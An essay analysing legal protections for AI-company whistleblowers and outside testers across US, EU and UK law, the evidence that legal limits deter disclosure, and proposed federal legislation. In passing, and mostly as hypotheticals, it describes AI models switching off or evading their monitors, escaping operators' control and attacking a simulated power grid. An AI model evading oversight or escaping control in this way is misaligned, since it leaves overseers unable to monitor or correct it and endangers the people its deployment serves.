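Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is unusually broad for an American statute (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of illegal conduct and of practices that the worker reasonably believes pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. The worker may report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes any member of Congress or a state legislature, but the press is not a listed recipient.

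Before going to a public body, the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The worker can skip that step when, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, the employer would probably destroy evidence, or a supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception would suit many AI safety staff, because executives have already read and rejected their warnings.

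If someone who works in California reports through James's portal, section 1107.1 may not protect them, because the "Attorney General" it lists is probably not New York's. Section 1102.5 covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without limiting it to Californian ones, so it would probably protect the report, but only if the report concerned a breach of law.

Illinois's AI law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects covered employees and requires internal reporting channels. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has violated SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The general act already protects any employee in Illinois who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety through the act's channels. Illinois is therefore an exception to the pattern of states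 protecting only reports of illegality, though *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception.

### When European law protects going public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 treats publication as a protected step that a person may take under stated conditions. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. They may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Article 15 also protects someone who makes the information public if either of these applies:

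- they reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, which is normally three months;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

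Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, and the Commission's proposal to delay the rules on high-risk systems did not change that date. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, nine months before the protection began. Before August 2026, AI employees could rely on the directive only if the failure they reported also broke EU rules in another field it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

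The directive also protects people against claims under NDAs, trade secret law and defamation law, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer in Paris who met the conditions of Article 15 could therefore give a newspaper the failure rate and the executives' decision. Sending the training method as well would be harder to justify as necessary.

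The main limit of the EU Whistleblower Directive is its subject matter. It protects people who report breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it, but it does not cover every danger. If no EU rule applies to an AI model, a whistleblower has to look to national law or the European Convention on Human Rights for protection.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect British workers who disclose information even if no law has been broken. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems, such as a crime, a failure to meet a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The conditions for protection are easiest to meet when workers tell their employer. They can also tell a regulator on an official list, or a member of Parliament, if they reasonably believe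 that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the recipient's listed remit. Britain has no general AI regulator, so an AI worker who wants to go to a regulator must find one whose remit covers the matter, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data.

Telling a newspaper is lawful under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must also meet one of three further conditions: having already told the employer or a listed regulator, reasonably fearing retaliation for telling them, or, where no listed regulator covers the subject, reasonably fearing that the employer would destroy the evidence. If the failure is exceptionally serious, the worker does not need to meet any of these three. A contract cannot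 remove these rights, but a worker loses them if making the disclosure is a crime, as it can be for staff bound by the Official Secrets Act.

Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, leaked information to the BBC about the chaotic 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan, and the department dismissed her after her identity came out. An employment tribunal ruled in her favour in 2025, finding it reasonable for her to have gone to the BBC. The decision does not bind other tribunals, but it shows that British judges will examine whether a leak was justified, a question that never arose in the Boeing auditors' case.

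The European Court of Human Rights applies a broader test under Article 10 of the Convention. In 2012 Raphaël Halet, who worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. A French television programme used them in a report on Luxembourg's favourable tax deals, which were lawful. Luxembourg's courts fined Halet €1,000, reasoning that the documents added too little to the public debate to outweigh the harm to PwC.

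In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber decided by 12 votes to 5 that the fine violated Article 10. It weighed six criteria, which it had first set out in a Moldovan case in 2008:

- whether the person had other effective channels;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- the public interest in the information;
- the harm that the disclosure caused;
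- the severity of the penalty.

The court held that disclosing lawful conduct can serve the public interest if the conduct provokes serious debate, although such a disclosure carries less weight than evidence of a crime. It also accepted that when the problem is an employer's ordinary, lawful business, internal channels may be useless and going to the media may be justified. Both points would help an AI employee, because much of what worries safety researchers breaks no rule and results from decisions that executives made openly. But the test gives less certainty than a statute, because nobody can know in advance how judges will weigh the criteria. Halet's final ruling came more than a decade after his disclosure.

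### One engineer, four recipients

Suppose the engineer works on the safety team of a publicly traded frontier developer in California. The company has told investors that customers can rely on its monitoring software. The engineer reasonably believes that this statement is securities fraud, and that the model could escape the hospitals' control and kill more than 50 patients in a single incident. These facts meet the American laws' requirements for who may report and what they may report, so only the recipient varies. In the other rows, the same engineer works in New York, the EU or Britain, and the release also breached the EU's AI Act.

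| Law | Supervisor | State attorney general (in Europe, the competent regulator) | Member of Congress (in Europe, of parliament) | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Not protected |
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected | Protected | Unclear; testimony to an official inquiry is protected | Not protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected | Not protected; the list names federal agencies | Protected | Not protected |
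| Dodd-Frank Act | Only if the engineer has also told the SEC | Not protected | Only if the engineer has also told the SEC | Not protected |
| New York, section 740 | Protected | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected | Protected | Depends on national law | Protected if Article 15's conditions are met |
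| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected | Protected if the matter is within the regulator's remit | Protected on the same terms | Protected if the stricter conditions are met |

If the company had told investors nothing false and broken no other law, section 1102.5 and the two federal acts would not protect the engineer. If the engineer had also worked on the product team instead of the safety team, section 1107.1 would not apply either. Neither Californian statute would then forbid the company from dismissing the engineer for warning a supervisor. In New York, section 740 would still protect the same warning.

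No American law in the table protects a disclosure to the reporter, but the engineer may still be able to get the facts to the public through Congress. The Constitution protects members from liability for what they say in the course of legislative business. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record.

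Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer could give the evidence of fraud to a senator, who could describe it at a hearing or do nothing with it. The trade secret immunity in section 1833(b) requires a disclosure in confidence, so an engineer who arranged for the senator to publish the training method might lose that immunity.

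## Evidence that legal limits deter disclosure

An engineer who cannot work out which of these laws applies may decide to tell nobody, even when the law would have protected a report. Employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it, as LawAI notes, so their silence can be costly. The argument that legal limits cause such silence has four steps:

1. Disclosure carries a legal risk that is expensive and hard to estimate.
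2. Because of that risk, people withhold disclosures that the law would have allowed.
3. The press, the authorities and the public therefore learn less about companies' failures.
4. Companies that expect less exposure behave worse.

Showing that legal limits keep information from the public requires separate evidence that whistleblowers suffer, that this deters their colleagues, and that the information stays hidden as a result. Colleagues may keep quiet out of loyalty, even when a whistleblower has suffered badly. If one employee stays silent, a reporter may still get the same facts from another.

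### Why silence is hard to measure

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the warnings that people decide not to give. Studies of whistleblowers cover only those who spoke up, who may have been braver than their colleagues or had less to lose. Surveys can reach people who kept quiet, but some of them will blame fear because it sounds more respectable than indifference, and the most frightened may not answer.

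In a 2011 survey of American workers, which the CFA Institute summarised, 45% had seen wrongdoing at work, and 65% of those had reported it. Of the witnesses who had not reported it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as the reason, which is about one in six of all witnesses. The figure does not separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of a hostile boss.

The best studies compare places where the risk of speaking out changed with places where it did not. If disclosures rise more where the risk fell, some people there had probably been holding back. None of these studies concerns AI companies.

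### What happens to employees who expose wrongdoing

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, and read roughly 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

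Employees exposed the misconduct in 17% of cases. The media and regulators outside finance each accounted for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for only 7%. Weighting cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. Some of that share probably belongs to insiders, because a newspaper got the credit whenever its story mentioned no other source.

Among employees who came forward under their own names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities as a result. In more than a third of the 27 employee cases, the employee stayed anonymous.

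*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports similar findings from a wider set of cases, covering whistleblowers in 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of them, and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously.

These figures support the first step, at least for people who are identified. They do not show how many others kept quiet, because the sample includes only exposed frauds. They also mostly record lost jobs, not lawsuits, so they are better evidence of weak protection from dismissal than of the threat of a claim under an NDA.

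Legal protection for employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not clearly lead them to expose more fraud. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light before the act and 13% afterwards. That fall is weak evidence against the act, because the later period lasted little more than two years and auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced the combined share of everyone else. Money had a clearer effect. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can collect part of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries.

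Skilled AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most accountants can, so being fired harms them less. But many AI employees hold shares worth far more than a year's salary, and whistleblowers get no reward for reporting a dangerous model if nobody has been defrauded.

### When speaking becomes less risky

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether the cost of losing a job deters employees from reporting problems. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from dismissal without changing the law on retaliation. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the workplace regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations and internal controls, where retaliation is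 more likely.

Employees already had a legal right to make those complaints, so this is good evidence for the second step. The effect would not be the same size at AI companies, since unemployment benefits mean little to a researcher who could lose a million dollars in shares. The study also examined changes in the financial cost of dismissal, not in the threat of a lawsuit.

Changes to NDA law provide more direct evidence. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, compared millions of employer reviews on Glassdoor before and after the laws took effect. The average rating fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*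 (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", and they became less likely to conceal details of their identity. An earlier draft by Sockin and colleagues found that work-related complaints to federal agencies increased too.

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) tests whether the same laws changed press coverage by comparing companies based in the three states with companies based elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. Coverage of the affected companies grew by roughly one non-financial article per company per year, mainly on legal issues, social responsibility and crime. Financial news and the companies' own press releases did not change. The new coverage was more negative, and more articles cited employees or anonymous sources, though an anonymous source need not be an employee.

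Together the two studies connect secrecy agreements to what the public learns, which is the third step. But they are imperfect evidence about contracts. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the effect may come from greater job security. In addition, the laws came out of the MeToo movement, which was already encouraging people to speak about harassment.

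The larger difficulty for AI is that the three states kept their trade secret protections and freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct. A log of a model evading its monitors is often confidential business information about something that breaks no law. Holstead and colleagues also found the effect only in companies with many employees and in companies that already received a lot of press attention. They suggest that a large workforce makes it harder to trace a leak. The leading AI companies get plenty of press attention, but a red-team report may have only a few dozen readers, which could make a leak easier to trace.

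### Whether companies behave worse when fewer people watch

The best-known evidence for the fourth step concerns the press. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) examines 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities of listed American companies after a local newspaper closed. Over the next three years, violations of federal law rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities in places that had kept their newspapers.

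Economic decline might cause both newspaper closures and more violations. To account for this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, and found the same rise in violations. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper. The researchers could count only the violations that regulators detected, so the true effect was larger if newspapers also help regulators find violations.

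The study shows that companies respond to scrutiny, but it examined closures, which remove reporters, while NDAs silence sources. Many reporters already cover the leading AI companies. The comparison fits best where outsiders can see nothing without an insider's help, as with models that a company uses only internally. The comparison also requires violations that can be counted, and much alarming behaviour by AI models breaks no rule.

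Protecting workers from dismissal can also make workplaces safer. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, courts in most American states began to let employees sue over dismissals that violated public policy, such as being fired for reporting a crime or claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injury and illness rates fell by 11% to 13% in states that adopted the rule. Statutory protections had less consistent effects and worked better where employers faced heavy penalties.

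Compensation claims raise an employer's insurance premiums, so this result may partly reflect companies improving safety to avoid claims rather than exposure. Injured workers also have a personal reason to complain, while a dangerous AI model may harm strangers instead.

### What AI testers and critics report

Direct evidence from the AI field is mostly testimony. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how uncertainty affects uninvited testers. Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney had banned, was one of the 23 people who wrote it. Some testers wait to see whether a company punishes the first person to try a method. Others share a finding only with close contacts, publish it late or choose milder tests, such as using text instead of disturbing images.

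The theory predicts these behaviours, but the evidence for them comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who were campaigning for more protection. It therefore shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Testers most often feared losing an account, which a company can close without going to court.

Critics outside the companies have also faced legal pressure. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, by NBC News's count. They included Encode and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

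OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and it wanted to know whether he was funding them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side on the restructuring, so a subpoena to Encode had some basis. A demand for a group's contacts with former employees is harder to justify, because insiders who fear exposure may stop talking to the group. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

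The subpoenas did not silence Johnston or Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, who both publicised them. Whether any insider stopped contacting either group is unknown, and it is the more important question. Another company, which remains unnamed, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that had asked the company's employees whether they wanted better internal reporting channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

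### The dismissal of January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the discrimination, as Sayidali and colleagues report.

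The timing fits both accounts, and outsiders cannot tell which is true. Even if her objections led to her dismissal, California's whistleblower statutes might not have helped her, because an adult chatbot mode may involve neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the law.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that the people still at the company will therefore be less willing to object. The second claim is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured whether they raised fewer objections afterwards.

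*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. An employee deciding whether to speak has to consider that either account could be true.

### Reasons for silence other than the law

AI workers also keep quiet where no contract stops them from speaking. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers with safety concerns held back during meetings because they feared for their reputations. An NDA does not stop workers from criticising a plan in front of colleagues. Researchers at the University of Manchester likewise concluded that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan to test this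 on a larger group.

If reputation and culture explain most of the silence, changing the law would achieve less than its advocates hope. But the legal and cultural explanations can overlap, because people who can lose their jobs without legal remedy have more reason to worry about what their managers think of them.

### Public dissent in 2026

The strongest evidence that legal limits have not broadly deterred AI employees from speaking publicly is how many did so in 2026. In July more than 1,100 signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

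In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Employees at several companies then met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise, and some urged top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A dozen employees spoke to the newspaper. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace.

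Coxon's warning also reached lawmakers. Later that month Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher AI rules, including a wider duty to report incidents in which a company loses control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins by AI agents as part of the public alarm behind the order.

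Companies published some unfavorable information themselves, as in OpenAI's misalignment reports and Anthropic's account of the visa applications. These accounts partly make up for insiders' silence, but companies choose what to include, and outsiders found several incidents first.

This record shows that fear has not silenced employees of AI companies as a group, but it is a weak test of whether the law deters individuals. Coxon had already resigned, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss him. A company can hardly fire hundreds of signatories, and several chief executives soon endorsed something close to what the letter requested.

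The reactions to Coxon suggest that people had been holding back. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." The messages do not show whether these colleagues had kept their view private because of the law, their careers or a belief that they could do more from inside.

### Warnings in general and documents in particular

These public statements were mostly opinions, which an ordinary NDA does not cover, and none depended on releasing a confidential document. They are therefore little evidence of whether the law deters people from releasing logs.

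Coxon criticised his employer under his own name, but people linked to the release of documents in 2026 were more cautious or fared worse. The OpenAI employees behind the leaked monitoring emails stayed anonymous, and the three researchers dismissed in October were accused of sharing confidential material. These are only a few cases, and people who leak documents would want anonymity in most industries.

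An employee who has signed a promise not to criticise a company can still find it hard to give a general warning. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such a promise until 2024. Transformer reported that when Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director, appeared on a London stage in November 2025, she stayed silent and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. She was obeying an arbitrator's order, so her silence was a direct effect of the law rather than a chilling effect.

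The two kinds of speech give the public different information. Coxon's posts showed that a well-placed researcher was frightened, but they could not show which safeguard had failed, how often, or who had known. Regulators and rivals' safety teams need those facts to prevent the same failure.

### Which steps still need testing

The first step is well supported for people who speak under their own names. The second and third have good support for complaints about workplace safety and harassment. The evidence for the fourth comes from studies of newspapers and dismissal law that do not involve secrecy agreements. For AI companies, the evidence for every step after the first comes from testimony and a few disputed cases.

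AIWI, with Coventry University, is surveying employees at six leading AI companies about what would stop them from raising concerns. AIWI collects no identifying data, which should encourage candour. But employees who volunteer to answer a whistleblowing group's questionnaire may have more concerns than their colleagues, so the results will be better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many employees face them.

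A survey experiment could measure how much the law itself affects people's willingness to disclose. Researchers would describe the same failure to every participant, such as a model switching off its monitor, and ask what they would do. They would tell a random subset that the law protected a report to the specified recipient, and the rest that it did not. Half of each group would have a general warning to disclose, and the other half a log. Any difference between the groups would come from the legal position and the type of material, not from culture or personality. However, people may be less willing to report at work than they say they are in a survey.

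For the third step, researchers could compare staff at the same companies in Europe and the United States, because legal protection has arrived unevenly. Since August 2026 the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, in some cases even when they go to the press. If European staff began to appear more often as sources and American staff did not, the law would be the most likely reason. Few staff know about any one incident, so a clear result could take years.

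The fourth step requires a measure of company behavior that does not depend on disclosures, because otherwise more disclosure would look like more misconduct. The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide this measure if auditors apply the same tests to every developer and researchers can see the findings.

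## Proposed protections for whistleblowers and testers

Legislators and advocacy groups have drafted changes to the law before there is better evidence of how much current law deters disclosure. Their proposals for insiders would mostly extend whistleblower law to more people, subjects and recipients of disclosures. Proposals for outside testers would discourage companies from suing them or closing their accounts.

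### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Grassley had written to OpenAI's Sam Altman the year before about the company's exit agreements, and his office presented the bill as a response to such contracts.

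The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors whether or not their jobs concern safety, so it would cover a salesperson as well as a red-teamer. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work. A hospital that uses an AI system would therefore have the same duties as the company that built it.

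These people could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe, even if they turn out to be wrong. They would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill also sets no minimum number of casualties, unlike California's section 1107.1.

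The bill protects disclosures to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not mention the press. An engineer whose company sold hospitals a model that switches off its own monitor could safely take the test results to a senator, even if releasing the model broke no law, but could still be fired for taking them to a newspaper.

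The rules on proof are the same as California's. A worker who wins would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration first.

Workers would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. They may have only 90 days to complain, because the bill's complaint procedure comes from an aviation statute with that deadline. Legal 500 describes the time limit as six years, twice what federal civil servants generally get, but that period applies to the lawsuit, which is open only to someone who has already complained to the department. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim unless judges decided that the six-year limit replaced the 90-day one.

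The bill also leaves a gap on trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, while existing trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. If the engineer gives an agency a confidential log about a danger that breaks no law, the company could claim that the disclosure was unlawful and fell outside the bill. A judge might well reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Extending the immunity to every report the bill protects would remove that uncertainty.

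### The attempt to pass it

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode, wrote to the committee's chair in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt must have failed. Legal 500 does not name an objector.

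A bill's failure by this route is weak evidence of opposition to it, because an objection can reflect a dispute over an unrelated bill. Senators of both parties blocked several bills this way in their last week before the election campaign, including one on children's online safety, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

If S. 1792 has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it under a new number and restart the committee process. They could use the same text.

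Two other bills could carry similar protections sooner. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, though senators file many more amendments than they adopt. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

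The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026, also has whistleblower provisions. Its sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte said they might be recombined for a vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Employees in California can currently use the state's general whistleblower statute to report breaches of SB 53's duties. If Congress removed those duties, employees would depend much more on whatever federal protection came with the package.

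### Amendments proposed in July 2026

The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, support S. 1792 but want a stronger version. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out their amendments, with draft wording, in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

They would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", so that reporting a substantial and specific danger would be enough for protection. Federal civil servants already have that protection, and judges have interpreted the standard for three decades. The phrase has no settled meaning, so an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as appropriate.

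OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack shows how that defence might work. If an employee had warned a federal agency on 7 July, when the company resumed its hacking tests, and had lost their job, OpenAI could have cited the weaknesses it had just fixed as evidence that it had already responded appropriately. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so the phrase is less of a burden than Gitau and colleagues suggest. But the two sides would still end up arguing about engineering decisions, and the company is better placed to win that argument.

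Every advanced model poses some danger, so without the phrase an employee could claim protection for reporting a risk that the company was managing well. But the words "substantial and specific" already exclude vague worries, and a needless report to an agency does little harm.

The amendments would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws. States have moved faster than Congress, so without this change a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules would have no federal protection. The change would help most where state law is weak, because a Californian employee who reports such a breach is usually protected already, while a colleague in another state may not be. The amendments would also add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients, removing doubt about whether the bill's "regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes state bodies.

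A third change would cover outside evaluators. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, so Transluce's assessors are not OpenAI's employees and probably not its contractors. S. 1792 would stop Transluce from dismissing them for a report about OpenAI, but would not stop OpenAI from punishing them. Yet they might notice that a developer had published only favourable results or misled a regulator. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection to employees of a public company's contractors.

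The usual remedies of reinstatement and back pay mean little to evaluators whom the company never employed, so the draft would let them sue directly in federal court. A judge could order the company to restore access it had cut off mid-project. It would be much harder to prove that a report was the reason a company didn't invite an evaluator back, and companies that feared such claims might admit fewer evaluators.

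The proposal on contracts is modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. S. 1792 would already make an NDA unenforceable against a protected report, but that helps only people who know their rights and are willing to test them. The amendment would forbid employers to impose or maintain an agreement that someone could reasonably understand as restricting such reports, even if nobody could show that the agreement had silenced anyone. The Institute for Law & AI observes that many companies write overly broad NDAs out of caution. A ban would give their lawyers a reason to write narrower ones.

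A ban on agreements that silence employees needs an agency to enforce it, because an employee who stays silent will not sue. The SEC can fine companies under its own rule. Gitau and colleagues would let the Secretary of Labor fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, but their draft attaches the fine to the clause on retaliation. The draft would have to extend the fine to the ban on agreements, unless Congress put that ban and the one on retaliation in the same clause.

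### Shares, timing and visas

Other amendments address ways in which AI employees are unusually exposed. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. S. 1792 provides for double back pay but does not specify whether that includes unvested shares, and the case law is unsettled. At that median, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 without it. The draft would expressly include equity.

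It would also presume retaliation if the employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California has done for several employment laws since 2024. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after her objections, might have benefited from such a rule, because the company would have had to produce evidence for its account. The rule could also help an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work and made a report first. The employer could rebut the presumption with records from before the report, so the risk is modest for companies that keep good records.

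Many AI researchers are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas and can lose the right to stay if their employer dismisses them. The draft would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and let affected workers stay for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Immigration policy is among the most divisive subjects in Congress, so this amendment could lose the bill support that the other amendments would not.

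The draft would let courts temporarily reinstate people while their cases continued, protect those who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, and make deliberate retaliation a crime. An executive who knowingly took part could face up to a year in prison, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions but hope that personal liability would deter executives who would not be troubled by damages the company pays.

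### Protecting disclosures to the press

The boldest amendment would protect public disclosure, which S. 1792 leaves out entirely. A worker could go to the press or the public if any of these conditions applied:

- they had reported the problem through internal or external channels, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- they reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
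- they reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. That is true of federal law on private employers, but Congress has for decades protected many disclosures that federal civil servants make to the press.

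Supporters of protecting public disclosure argue mainly that current law makes people either stay within official channels that may not work or lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because it would let companies move quickly while allowing staff to raise the alarm if something went wrong.

That argument is stronger in the United States than in Europe. No American agency has a general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If the engineer tells an agency about the hospital model and the release broke no law, even sympathetic officials may do nothing, whereas a newspaper article could warn the hospitals.

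One objection is that the rule would expose trade secrets. The amendment would not protect someone who quietly handed secrets to a new employer, but it sets no limit on how much a person may publish once they are allowed to go public. If the company ignored the engineer's warning, the engineer could claim protection for publishing the full 40-page report, including the training method. Congress could prevent this by adopting the EU directive's condition that the disclosure must reasonably seem necessary to reveal the problem.

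Security raises a similar objection, and excluding classified information does little to address it, because officials generally cannot classify a company's tests of its own model. The draft would protect an employee who published a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a nerve agent, because the prompt would be unclassified and the danger would be imminent and serious. Congress could exclude technical details that would substantially help someone cause the harm, while still letting the employee reveal that the prompt existed and that the company had released the model anyway.

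Whistleblowers can also be wrong. An employee who finds a log of a model attacking a power grid may not know that the grid was simulated. A regulator can demand the surrounding records before acting, but a newspaper usually cannot, and the company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more secrets. A reasonable-belief standard deliberately protects people who make honest mistakes, because few would come forward if they had to be certain. The best safeguard against publishing such mistakes is to require whistleblowers to go to an authority first when there is time.

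Gitau and colleagues intend public disclosure as a last resort, but the "or" in their draft's first condition would let someone complain to a manager, wait, and go to a reporter without approaching any official. The third condition would let a person skip the regulator because they feared retaliation from their boss. Congress could instead follow the EU directive, which normally requires a report to an authority first.

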